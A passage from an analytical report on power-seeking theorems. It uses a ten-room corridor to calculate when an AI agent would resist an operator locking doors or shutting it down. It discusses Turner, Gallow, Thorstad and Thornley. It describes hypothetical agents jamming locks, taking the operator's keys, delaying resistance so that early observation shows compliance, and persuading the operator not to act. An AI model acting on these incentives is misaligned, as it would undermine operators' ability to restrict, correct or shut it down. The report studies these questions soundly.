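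Most sets of permissions combine both patterns. If we add a third room that needs only the card, the robot starts with a POWER of 3/4. Cancelling the code first lowers POWER by 1/12, and then cancelling the card lowers it by another 1/6. Cancelling the card first lowers POWER by 1/4, and then cancelling the code doesn't lower it further. The total loss is 1/4 either way. Even after the card is gone, the code still matters, because giving the card back would restore two rooms to a robot that still had the code and only one to a robot that did not. An operator who saw only the second step in the card-first order might miss this and conclude that the code was harmless.

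### Restrictions the agent can undo

The losses so far are permanent. Proposition 5.5 in Turner and colleagues limits how much an agent can lose when it can reverse a change itself. Suppose that all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, and that the agent can move from state *s* to state *s′*, or back, in one step with certainty. Then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (1 − γ)(c − b).

To see why, suppose *s* has the higher POWER and the agent is in *s′*. It can spend the next step returning to *s*. That step has a weight of 1 − γ and brings a reward of at least *b*, and from then on the agent can do as well as it could have done starting from *s*. Therefore

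POWER(s′) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(s).

Rearranging this gives a loss of at most (1 − γ)(POWER(s) − b). Since POWER(*s*) is at most *c*, the stated limit follows.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The second figure is about as much power as the robot loses to the first permanent lock in the corridor, and far less than it loses to the last. So a patient robot loses very little power even to the last lock if it can undo that lock in one step. If it needs *k* steps, applying the same argument *k* times gives a limit of (1 − γᵏ)(c − b), which is about 0.096 for ten steps at γ = 0.99.

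The proof assumes that the agent can return through its own actions, so it does not cover a door that only the operator can unlock. An exception would be an operator who always unlocked the door on request, because in a model that treats the operator as part of the environment, asking would be an action that reliably leads back.

Some protection remains if the operator might unlock the door by chance. Suppose the robot can wait in the corridor, and at each step the operator unlocks the door with probability *q*, whatever the robot does. The same reasoning limits the loss to

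(c − b) × (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γq).

At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 0.02 if the operator has a one in two chance of unlocking the door at each step. If the chance is one in a hundred, the limit rises to about 0.5. That is more than the loss of POWER from any single permanent lock in the corridor, so the limit is no longer informative. An agent that is told a restriction is temporary therefore learns little about how much POWER it will lose unless it also has some idea of how soon the restriction is likely to end.

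### How many goals lose along the way

POWER can fall at every step even if most goals lose nothing at some steps. When the operator locks the first of the ten doors, nine tenths of goals lose nothing. The comparison still satisfies the technical definition of "most", because some goals lose and none gain.

Over all nine locks, a goal avoids any loss only if it ranks the last open room highest, so nine goals in ten lose at some point. But they do not lose often. The average number of locks that lower a given goal's best reward is

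1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 ≈ 1.93.

A goal loses at all nine removals only if it ranks the rooms, from best to worst, in the exact order the operator locks them. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings does this.

A similar gap appears even when each step lowers the best available reward for most goals, because a claim about "most" goals compares only two states at a time. Suppose the robot can enter rooms A, B and C. The operator closes these and opens D and E, then later closes D and E and opens F. If the six rooms have different rewards, every ranking of them occurs equally often among the rearranged reward functions. The first change lowers the best available reward for the three fifths of goals under which A, B or C is the best of the first five rooms. The second lowers it for the two thirds under which D or E is the best of the last three. Both changes lower it for only one third of goals.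 This happens when the best of all six rooms is A, B or C, which has a probability of 1/2, and D or E has a higher reward than F, which has an independent probability of 2/3.

A weaker conclusion does hold for a whole series of pure removals. No step lets the agent achieve any goal better than before, so the agent can't achieve any goal better at the end than it could at the start.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a condition under which a restriction makes an agent worse off whatever its goal, as long as it cares at all which outcome occurs. The paper describes an agent's options as *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each possible outcome, and allows the agent to randomise between plans. The condition is that every lottery available after the restriction lies in the interior of the old set of lotteries, so that the agent could previously have shifted the probabilities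 a little in any direction. The paper suggests that losing general-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power may come close to satisfying this condition.

In the corridor, an unreliable motor would have the same effect. Suppose the robot enters the room it has chosen 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the ten rooms at random. If the operator lowers this figure to 80%, every goal that doesn't value all the rooms equally loses something. With uniform rewards, the cost in POWER is

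0.1 × (10/11 − 1/2) ≈ 0.041,

which is four and a half times the cost of the first lock, even though all ten doors are still open. Limiting an agent's general resources can therefore affect far more goals than withdrawing one specific outcome.

### Kreps and the preference for flexibility

Economists had studied a similar choice decades earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who chooses a set of items now and picks one item from it later. The person has a preference for flexibility if they always consider a set at least as good as any of its subsets. Kreps also allowed them to prefer two sets combined to either set alone.

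Kraus and Sagi illustrate the result with a menu of two items, *a* and *b*. If someone strictly prefers this menu to *a* alone and to *b* alone, Kreps's theorem implies that they act as if they were unsure of their future tastes. Someone who was sure they would want *a* would see no value in keeping *b* available.

Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes the value that Kreps's theorem assigns to a menu *A* as

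V(A) = Σ π(s) × max uₛ(x),

where the sum covers every possible future taste *s*, π(*s*) is the probability of that taste, and uₛ(*x*) is how much a person with that taste would value item *x*. The maximum is over the items on the menu. Except for its scaling and the treatment of the present state's reward, POWER has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes and visit distributions in place of items. The proof of submodularity therefore also applies to menus. A person loses at least as much from the removal of a dish when the menu is already short.

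The two theories differ in who is uncertain. Kreps inferred from a person's choices between menus that the person was unsure what they would want. Turner and colleagues start from a distribution over goals, which can represent an outside observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal, but the agent in their model knows its own goal. A robot that is sure room 7 is best for it therefore has no use for room 4. If the robot instead expected its operator to assign it a new task tomorrow and wanted to do well at that task, it would be uncertain in the same way as Kreps's chooser and would have reason to value room 4.

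### Restrictions that also open up new options

The claim that no goal benefits applies only when options are removed and none are added. In practice, a restriction often adds options too. An operator might replace an agent's web browser with a curated database that holds less material but includes documents the agent could not reach before. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that most choices, if not all, involve trade-offs of this kind, so one set of options will rarely contain all of another.

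The same paper proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can reliably predict which of two situations an agent is more likely to choose, if we make only three neutral assumptions about its goals: no outcome is special in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares which outcome occurs.

The proof compares two situations. With ten outcomes, they work like this:

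- With a *veto*, the agent can rule out one outcome, and chance then picks one of the other nine with equal probability.
- With a *boost*, the agent can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, while each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

An agent that likes nine outcomes and dislikes one does better with the veto, which guarantees it a reward of 1, than with the boost, which gives it an average of 11/12. An agent that likes just one outcome does better with the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/9. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose the veto or the boost therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common.

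POWER still assigns each situation a number once someone specifies a distribution of goals. With independent uniform rewards, the boost has a POWER of about 0.568 and the veto about 0.545. If the agent instead dislikes exactly one outcome under every goal, the veto has a POWER of 1 and the boost 11/12. So an operator who replaces a veto with a boost must know something about the agent's likely goals to tell whether the change lowers its power.

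Pure removals avoid the problem. The paper proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to choose a set of lotteries than a smaller set contained in it, for any distribution of goals that meets the neutral assumptions. When the two sets are equally good for its goal, the agent chooses between them at random, so the removed lotteries affect its choice only when one of them is strictly better than every lottery that remains.

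Having fewer options can also help an agent that expects to choose badly later. Someone trying to eat less sugar might prefer a menu without dessert. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) relaxes the two substantive assumptions of Kreps's theorem, which leaves room for such a preference for commitment. POWER cannot measure this benefit because it assumes the agent will always follow the best policy for an unchanging goal.

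In bargaining, however, a restriction can help even an agent that always chooses well. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on a part that the seller would sell for as little as $50. The seller knows the limit and holds out for $90. If the operator visibly lowers the limit to $60, the seller may accept $60 rather than lose the sale. The purchasing agent can offer fewer prices, but it can now get the part for $60, which was impossible under the $100 limit.

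This does not contradict the result about subsets. The lower limit changed the seller's behaviour, and the seller is part of the agent's environment, so the agent's new outcomes are not a subset of its old ones. If an agent deals with other people or programs, its operator cannot tell whether a restriction is a pure removal without also considering how they will respond to it.

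## When a lost option gives an agent reason to resist

Suppose the operator of the ten-room corridor is about to lock room 4 and has no plans to lock anything else. The robot cannot get inside before the lock turns, but it can jam the lock. The power-seeking theorems seem to supply an argument that it will:

- Locking room 4 lowers the robot's POWER.
- Therefore, jamming the lock is optimal for most goals.
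- The robot has one of those goals and acts optimally.
- Jamming the lock is possible and costs little.
- Therefore, the robot will jam the lock.

The premise about POWER is secure if the distribution of goals is broad. But an action that preserves POWER is not always optimal for most goals, and even when it is, "most" can mean that one goal in ten favours the action and the other nine are indifferent. We also can't infer anything about a particular robot from a share of goals unless something connects that share to how the robot got its goal. Most of the work discussed below assumes a random goal, which is the assumption most favourable to the argument.

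### When keeping options open is a detour

In a counterexample by Turner and colleagues, the action leading to more POWER is usually not optimal. Three rooms in a row are enough to reproduce it. A robot in a hall can enter room A or room B. It can stay in any room or move from A to B and from B to C, but it can never go back. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

In the limit as γ approaches 1, room A has a POWER of 3/4 because the robot can still settle in any of the three rooms. Room B has a POWER of 2/3 because A is no longer available. Yet a very patient robot should enter A only if A is the best room, which has probability 1/3. If B or C is best, going through A wastes a step in a worse room.

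The two measures give different results because a minority of goals gain far more from keeping A available than the others lose. A third of goals gain an average of 1/4 per step for as long as the robot runs. The other two thirds lose only one step, which hardly affects the average for a patient agent. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median. They also show that the problem does not depend on the uniform distribution. An action can lead to more POWER for most reward functions (in their technical sense of "most") without being optimal for most.

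An agent may therefore give up options to reach a good outcome sooner. A robot that ranks room 7 highest will walk into it as soon as it can, losing the other nine rooms, and will ignore whatever the operator is doing to room 4. The operator could not conclude from this that the robot was deferential.

Turner and colleagues call a choice between two actions a fork in the road when the actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap, and one set contains a copy of the other. At a fork, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER. They think forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The three rooms are not a fork, because the robot can reach B and C whichever door it takes.

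It is less obvious whether the lock on room 4 is a fork. The robot can settle in room 7 whether or not it jams the lock. It faces a fork if settling there with the lock jammed is a different outcome from settling there with the lock unjammed, but not otherwise.

### One outcome or two

The share of goals that favour jamming the lock is easy to calculate if the agent maximises average reward, every long-run outcome has a different reward, and all rearrangements of those rewards are equally likely.

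Suppose first that the robot's history doesn't matter, so settling in room 7 is the same outcome whether or not it jammed the lock. Jamming the lock is then strictly better only under the 1 goal in 10 that ranks room 4 highest, and it makes no difference under the other nine. If the operator is about to lock *k* of *n* rooms at once, resisting is strictly better under a share *k*/*n* of the goals.

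Now suppose that "room 7 after jamming the lock" and "room 7 after letting the operator lock room 4" are different outcomes with unrelated rewards. The robot has ten outcomes available if it resists and nine if it complies. Each of the nineteen is equally likely to be the best, so resisting wins with probability 10/19, or about 53%. The general formula is

n/(2n − k).

If the operator locks nine rooms at once, the formula gives 10/11, or 91%, as the share of goals that favour resisting. Switching the robot off gives the same figure, since it also leaves one outcome against ten. If outcomes aren't distinguished by their histories, the figure for nine rooms is 90%. The distinction therefore makes almost no difference to a drastic restriction, which may be why it gets little attention in arguments about off-switches. But for the first of several small restrictions, it raises the share from a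 tenth to just over half.

The theorem about average-optimal policies applies under both counts. In each case, resisting is at least as likely to be optimal as complying for most reward distributions, so the theorem does not help to choose between the counts.

Gallow discusses the choice under different names. In a *small world* decision, some outcome could follow from more than one of the available acts. In a *grand world* decision, outcomes include which act the agent chose, so no two acts share one. He argues that grand world decisions are the right ones to consider, because real agents can care about what they do as well as what they end up with. An AI that mainly wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take resources from people, and a small world model rules out that preference. He notes that many formal treatments, including Turner and colleagues',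 begin with small worlds.

But unrelated rewards are implausible in the corridor, because a robot that values being in room 7 will presumably value it about as much whatever happened to room 4. Suppose the room determines nearly all of the reward, and the robot's history adds or subtracts a tiny random amount. Room 4 is best for 1 goal in 10, and resisting is better for those goals. For the other 9 in 10, the tiny amount determines whether resisting is better, and either result is equally likely. Resisting is therefore better for 1/10 + 9/20, or 55%, of goals.

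So resisting is better under a majority of goals, even when almost nothing is at stake under nine tenths of all goals. This result depends on the tiny amounts being random. If every goal also included a slight penalty for interfering with locks, resisting would be better under only about 10% of them.

The same 55% follows from the assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an indifferent agent chooses at random. The paper defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between two actions. Ranking one action's consequences above the other's is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked action, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is almost certain to. Each condition must hold for every distribution of utility functions that the paper's neutral assumptions allow.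 Keeping room 4 open is strictly convergent but far from absolutely convergent, since 45% of random agents would let the door lock.

### What resistance costs

Almost any act of resistance takes some time or effort. Under the nine in ten goals that are indifferent, the robot does better by complying if the outcome is the same whether or not it resists, however little time or effort resistance would take. Under the remaining goal, resistance is worthwhile only if the difference between the robot's best room and its second best outweighs the time or effort.

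Suppose jamming the lock delays the robot by one step, the corridor gives no reward, and the rooms have independent uniform rewards. A robot that ranks room 4 highest should accept the delay only if

γ × reward of room 4 > reward of the next-best room.

The share of all goals that meet both conditions is γ⁹/10, which is 9.1% at γ = 0.99 and 3.9% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, impatience alone removes more than half of the goals that would otherwise give an agent a reason to resist.

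A one-off delay does not matter to an agent that maximises average reward, but a lasting loss of reward does. Suppose keeping the lock jammed lowers the robot's reward by 0.1 at every step from then on. The table gives the share of goals for which resisting is strictly better, again with independent uniform rewards.

| Removal | Cost per step | Same outcomes either way | Distinct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
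| One room of ten | 0 | 10% | 53% |
| One room of ten | 0.1 | 3.5% | 19% |
| Nine rooms of ten at once | 0 | 90% | 91% |
| Nine rooms of ten at once | 0.1 | 80% | 81% |

The penalty for resisting greatly reduces resistance to the first lock but only slightly reduces resistance to the mass closure. With the penalty, most goals no longer favour resisting the first lock, even when outcomes are distinct. The same penalty deters resistance less as fewer rooms remain open, because each loss is then larger. If outcomes are the same either way, about 40% of goals favour accepting a penalty of 0.1 per step to stop the operator from locking one of the last two open rooms.

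The number of goals affected can also be a poor guide to the strength of the incentive, as the unreliable motor from the previous section shows. If the operator reduces the motor's reliability from 90% to 80%, an agent loses some reward under almost every random goal, so a random agent would almost certainly prevent the change if it could do so without losing reward. This is absolute convergence. But the loss is always less than 0.1 per step, so if resisting reduces reward by 0.1 per step, protecting the motor isn't worthwhile under any goal, whereas keeping room 4 is worthwhile under 3.5% of goals. If resisting reduces reward by only 0.02 per step, protecting the motor is worthwhile under almost every goal and protecting the room under about 8%.

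To predict whether an agent will resist a restriction, an operator therefore needs to know how many goals the restriction would hinder, how much it would hinder each one, and how much resisting would hinder them.

### Ten broom cupboards

In the counts above, every final outcome is a plausible candidate for the best. Thorstad exploits this in the Dreamland problem by replacing shutdown with a large network of trivial states, and an operator could do the same with a lock.

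Suppose the operator also opens two broom cupboards when locking room 4, and the robot can stay in either forever. If each room counts as a different outcome depending on whether the robot complies or resists, the robot has eleven outcomes if it complies and ten if it resists, so resisting is better with a probability of 10/21, or 48%. If the rooms are the same outcomes either way, the robot does better by resisting under one goal in twelve, does better by complying under two, and is indifferent under the other nine. Ten cupboards would be enough to make complying better under more goals than resisting, even if the operator locked nine rooms at once.

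Thorstad presents his version as a dilemma. If a defender of the theorems accepts the result and agrees that most agents would choose the trivial states, then the danger is easy to remove, since designers need only teach their systems about Dreamland. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) sets a general requirement, which he calls threat durability, that an argument for existential risk from AI must identify a threat without an easy fix. One could reply that a fixable threat shows how others might arise, but Thorstad answers that this needs a separate argument that draws on the mathematics of the theorems.

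One could instead say that a sophisticated agent would value all the cupboards about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The best reply is to merge outcomes that no plausible goal would tell apart and count what is left.

POWER can account for this because it can be calculated for any distribution of bounded rewards. If every reward function in the distribution gives all the cupboards the same reward, two cupboards add no more POWER than one. Ten rooms that people would use for ten different purposes still count as ten, so under most goals, having them is still better than being switched off.

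This reply has two problems. First, the theorems cover every rearrangement of a set of rewards, including those that give one cupboard a reward of 1 and its neighbour 0. Anyone who counts the cupboards as one outcome has to justify a narrower range of goals without help from the theorems. Second, the rule of counting near-identical outcomes as one also applies to the rooms, so "room 7 after jamming the lock" and "room 7 after letting the operator lock room 4" should count as one outcome. That restores the count in which only one goal in ten gives the agent a reason to resist. The reply is therefore a better defence of the argument about off-switches than of the argument about a single lock.

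### What random desires favour

Gallow considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are selected at random. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value for her, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that how much she values some worlds is independent of how much she values others.

Under these assumptions, in a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. If jamming the lock and leaving it alone each led to a fixed result with no further choices, Sia would be as likely to jam it as to leave it alone. Gallow finds a bias only when Sia has more than two acts to choose from or will face later choices, and he identifies three kinds.

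One bias Gallow identifies is towards acts that allow more choices later. In his example, an agent called Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes of independent and identically distributed value, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because the first prize has only a 1/5 chance of being the best. Gallow shows that the bias does not depend on how she plans. An agent that commits to a complete plan will probably wait because most plans begin with waiting. An agent that predicts its own later choices will probably wait because it compares one prize with the best of the rest.

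An agent may also be biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, half of all random desires strictly favour keeping her desires, and the other half are indifferent. If she may also care about whether her desires change, the chance that she keeps them is 2/3 when all the outcomes have independent and identically distributed values. The two formulas for locked rooms give the same figures when the operator locks one of two rooms. Retraining an agent can thus rule out an outcome as effectively as locking a room, even though the option remains available.

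The third bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures this by squaring the probabilities of an act's possible outcomes, adding them and taking the square root. A certain outcome scores 1, an even chance of two outcomes scores 0.71, and an even chance of ten scores 0.32. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, a higher score makes an act more likely to be her best choice in a one-off grand world decision with at least three acts. The effect is modest, and in his illustration the three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being her best choice.

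These biases can conflict when an agent considers resisting. Jamming the lock keeps more rooms available, but it also leaves more to chance, because the operator might respond in many different ways. In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow acknowledged this conflict for acts that lead to more choices and wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

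He does not find a bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that having more choices later is different from staying alive. At each turn, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps her alive, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible decisions, so random desires favour it, even though it may kill her.

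Gallow adds that an outcome can be *more* likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He also argues that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he values more and might fail. Having more options also has drawbacks, since choosing takes longer and other people may resent the person who has them.

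All of these results assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the value of "room 7 after jamming the lock" is no more closely related to the value of "room 7 after letting the operator lock room 4" than to the value of any other outcome. If similar outcomes tend to have similar values, many of the preferences behind a result such as 53% will be weak, and a small penalty will reverse them.

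Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, objects that the incentive to avoid human override does not depend on a distribution of goals. For any goal that requires the agent to operate for some period, shutting the agent down before that period ends makes success less likely. Clark limits this claim to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no corrective value in human intervention. He also excludes goals whose success depends on the welfare of the people who hold the override.

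This is a good argument about shutdown, but it does not carry over to a single lock. A robot that wants to settle in room 7 needs to keep running, but it does not need room 4. Locking room 4 reduces its chance of success only if the lock makes some further interference more likely. Clark also grants that we cannot make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size. On his account, an agent that would be better off without the override has an incentive to weaken it only if the agent would gain more than it lost by some way of doing so.

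### Keeping a door open and taking the keys

If the robot jams one lock, it prevents the operator from removing one option. Taking the operator's keys would also prevent that, but it would give the robot control over something that belonged to the operator. People arguing about power-seeking often infer the drastic act from the modest one, and the theorems do not support that inference.

For a single removal, jamming the lock and taking the keys both keep the same ten rooms open. If the rooms are the same outcomes either way, the robot gains nothing extra by taking the keys and should usually jam the lock, which tends to be easier and less likely to provoke a response. If the robot's history makes the outcomes distinct, there are nine outcomes after complying, ten after jamming the lock and ten after taking the keys, so some form of resistance is best with a probability of 20/29, or 69%.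 Without the option of taking the keys, the probability was 53%. Listing another way to resist raises the probability of resistance, even though it gives the robot no new room to enter.

Thorstad calls the wider problem premise shifting. To support the conclusion that AI will disempower humanity, one needs to show that agents are likely to pursue some aim to a degree that would do so. The theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad considers two ways to bridge the gap:

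- *Keeping options open might require taking resources*, both to use them and to stop people from using them to close options off. He answers that valuing options does not mean valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He also cites Gallow's point that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because there would be fewer agents to interact with.
- *Seeking POWER might already be dangerous in itself.* He answers that an agent could seek POWER in order to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

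He also points out that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would serve many of his aims, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A robot could likewise have a use for room 4 and still judge that this doesn't justify interfering with the operator.

Other work directly models an agent taking resources. Thorstad describes a model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2015) that divides the universe into regions and gives an agent resources to allocate among them. The agent loses nothing by draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to drain that region if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. This result is closer to a claim about power over others, but it assumes the agent is indifferent to the region where the people live.

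An agent can also weaken an operator's control without taking anything. Clark observes that a goal of protecting human welfare rules out destroying people, but not making them less likely to use their override. The robot might persuade the operator that room 4 should stay open, or become so useful there that nobody wants to lock it. Either could be harmless, but it would count as resistance if the room would otherwise have been locked.

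If the operator will try to lock only one room, the robot has no use for the keys once it has jammed that lock. Taking them is worthwhile only if the robot expects the operator to come back and lock another room.

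## How expecting further removals changes the choice

When an operator plans to lock nine doors one at a time, a *short-sighted* robot judges each lock as if it were the last, while a *far-sighted* robot also considers the locks it expects later. Foresight often makes a robot resist sooner, but in some cases it makes the robot wait or give up resisting.

The corridor figures below are this report's own calculations for the ten-room example. They assume independent uniform rewards and, unless stated otherwise, a robot that maximises average reward. The operator keeps the robot in the corridor until the operator has finished locking doors.

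### A robot that knows its goal

Suppose the operator picks a random order for the nine locks and posts it on the wall. If resisting doesn't lower the robot's reward, stopping just the first lock is again worthwhile under 10% of goals. If the first lock is the robot's only chance to stop all nine, the share is 90%, the same as when the operator locks nine rooms at once. If resisting lowers the robot's reward by 0.06 at every step from then on, the first share falls from 10% to about 5%, and the second from 90% to about 84%.

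These shares assume that the robot knows the order. If the operator keeps the order secret, every robot with a single favourite room could lose from the first lock, because it might be on that room. The expected loss averages 0.009 for the first lock alone and 0.409 for the whole series. If intervening itself loses the robot 0.06, stopping the first lock alone is worthwhile under about one goal in 10,000, while stopping the whole series is worthwhile under almost every goal.

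### A robot that is waiting for a task

Now suppose the robot wants to do well at whatever task it gets, but will learn what that task is only after the last lock has turned. Like Kreps's chooser, it has a reason to keep rooms it may never use. Its expected reward is the corridor's POWER, minus 0.06 per step if it resists.

A short-sighted robot compares 0.06 with the loss from the next lock, which is 1/(n(n + 1)) when *n* rooms are open. That loss is 0.05 with four rooms open and 0.083 with three. The robot therefore accepts seven locks and resists the eighth, when three rooms remain.

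A far-sighted robot that can stop the whole series with one act, such as taking the operator's keys, compares 0.06 with 0.409 and resists at once. It does not need to foresee all nine locks to do so:

| Locks foreseen, including the next | Rooms open when the robot first resists | Foreseen loss at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.076 |

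Resistance can be worthwhile even when further removals are not certain. If the robot has only one chance to act, and the operator will either stop after the first lock or turn all nine, a 13% chance that the operator will turn all nine is enough.

If stopping a lock means losing 0.2, the difference between the two robots is even larger. No single lock causes a loss that large, so the short-sighted robot accepts all nine, while the far-sighted one still stops the first.

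Foresight matters much less if each act of resistance stops only one lock. Suppose the operator makes nine attempts, and each lock the robot jams costs it another 0.06 per step. The far-sighted robot chooses how many rooms to keep:

| Rooms kept | Locks jammed | Expected reward after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.607 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.630 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.620 |

The far-sighted robot jams two locks and keeps three rooms. The short-sighted robot also ends up with three rooms, because it accepts seven locks and then jams the last two. Each additional room is worth less than the one before, so judging the locks one at a time gives the best total.

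The far-sighted robot would still rather take the keys than jam two locks, as long as taking them reduces its reward by less than 0.279 per step. It lacked this incentive when the operator planned to lock only one room.

If the operator tries again after every failure, a robot that looks ahead may resist less. With three rooms open, the short-sighted robot jams the lock each time, because losing a room would lower its expected reward by 0.083 and jamming lowers it by only 0.06. After five attempts, its expected reward has fallen to 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would have had by accepting every lock. A far-sighted robot that knows the operator will never give up doesn't jam any locks.

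### The value of waiting to resist

So far, the far-sighted robot has had a reason to act early because acting late would save fewer rooms. But if it can stop the series of removals at any step, the theorems can favor waiting instead.

Suppose the robot loses nothing by resisting and can settle in any room still open when it stops the series. Suppose also that "room 7 with no locks turned" and "room 7 with three locks turned" are different outcomes with unrelated rewards. Stopping before the first lock leaves ten outcomes, stopping after one lock leaves nine, and so on down to one if the robot never stops the series. That makes 55 outcomes, 45 of which are available only if the robot lets the first lock turn.

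By the theorem of Turner and colleagues on average reward, most goals therefore favour waiting. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, the robot resists at the first lock with probability 10/55, or 18%. For *n* rooms, the probability is

n ÷ (n(n + 1)/2) = 2/(n + 1).

If the robot could act only before the first lock, it would resist with probability 91%, the same as if the operator locked nine rooms at once. The whole difference between locking the rooms one at a time and locking them all at once therefore comes from the robot being able to resist later.

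This doesn't make the robot compliant in the long run. It has only a 1 in 55 chance of letting all nine locks turn, and a 62% chance of stopping the series by the fourth lock. An operator who watched only the first lock would usually see the robot let it turn, even though 98% of goals favour stopping the series at some point.

These figures depend on treating the same room as a different outcome after each lock, which is questionable for the reasons given earlier. If only the robot's room matters and the order of locking is posted on the wall, the robot loses nothing by waiting until its favourite room is next. Only 10% of goals then give it a strict reason to resist the first lock, the same share as if no other locks were coming.

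Waiting can also spare the agent the loss from resisting if the operator might stop anyway. Take the robot that is waiting for a task, and suppose that after the first lock the operator either stops for good or goes on to lock the other eight. The robot can end the series now, at a loss of 0.06 per step, or wait to see what the operator does. The table shows how likely the operator must be to stop for waiting to be the better choice.

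| Cost of stopping the series at the second lock | Chance of the operator stopping that makes waiting better |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | above 15% |
| 0.12 | above 58% |
| Resistance no longer possible | above 87% |

An agent that expects resistance to get harder has more reason to resist early. Resistance could get harder if an early removal took away a tool the agent would need to interfere with later ones.

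### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) studies when an agent will accept a loss now to influence whether someone later presses its shutdown button. An ideal agent would shut down when someone pressed the button, would not try to prevent or cause the button press, and would otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press.

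The theorems concern a trained agent with preferences between *trajectories* (sequences of states and actions) and between lotteries over trajectories. The probabilities in these lotteries are the agent's own beliefs. The theorems do not assume a reward function or a random goal.

In the setting of the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. The chance of a press might then be 50%, 10% or 90%, respectively. By the theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause it if it prefers the button pressed.

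The proof treats each action as giving some chance of each of the same two results, the button being pressed or unpressed. It assumes that the agent does not care whether it tampered with the button, apart from the effects (*Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation*), and that it prefers a higher chance of whichever result it prefers. The remaining conditions require the agent to think one step ahead, to have transitive preferences that do not depend on what else is available, and to be indifferent when probability moves between equally good results.

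The Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent will often have a preference about the button. It adds the condition of *Completeness*, which means that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent might discover facts and always prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. If a trajectory of either length can contain zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. If it were indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two, it would have to prefer a long one with three to that same short one.

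The Third Theorem is about patience. Write ⟨i, j⟩ for a trajectory in which the agent gets utility *i* at an early step and *j* at a later one, and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ for one in which someone presses the button before the later step. Other steps can come before, between and after these two. The agent is patient about a particular trade if it would give up *e* early to gain *ke* later, and would refuse an extra *e* early if that meant losing *le* later. For every such trade, at least one of these statements is true:

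- The agent prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩.
- The agent prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩.

Suppose the agent likes ⟨i, j⟩ at least as much as ⟨i, shutdown⟩. A patient agent prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, so the first statement follows by transitivity. If the agent instead prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩, it likes ⟨i + e, j − le⟩ even less than ⟨i, j⟩ because it is patient, so the second statement follows. One of these cases must apply because the agent's preferences are complete. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the utilities and the time of the press.

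In Thornley's example, the agent would rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than discover 50 facts at the first step and then be shut down. Thornley infers that it would use all the resources it could have put into finding those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown instead. A more patient agent will give up more early on for the same later gain. But impatient agents are less useful, so Thornley describes a trade-off between patience and the ability to shut an agent down.

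### From a button to a series of locks

The Second Theorem holds for any lotteries, so it applies unchanged to removals. The short and long trajectories become trajectories with and without a particular lock. If the operator's series can end after any number of locks from zero to nine, the same limit applies to each pair of endings, so the agent prefers one ending to the other in at least five sixths of the pairs.

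The proof of the Third Theorem also still holds. It uses shutdown only as an alternative for the agent to compare with ⟨i, j⟩, so a future with fewer rooms can replace shutdown. The assumption about what matters to the agent then has to cover which locks have turned and when.

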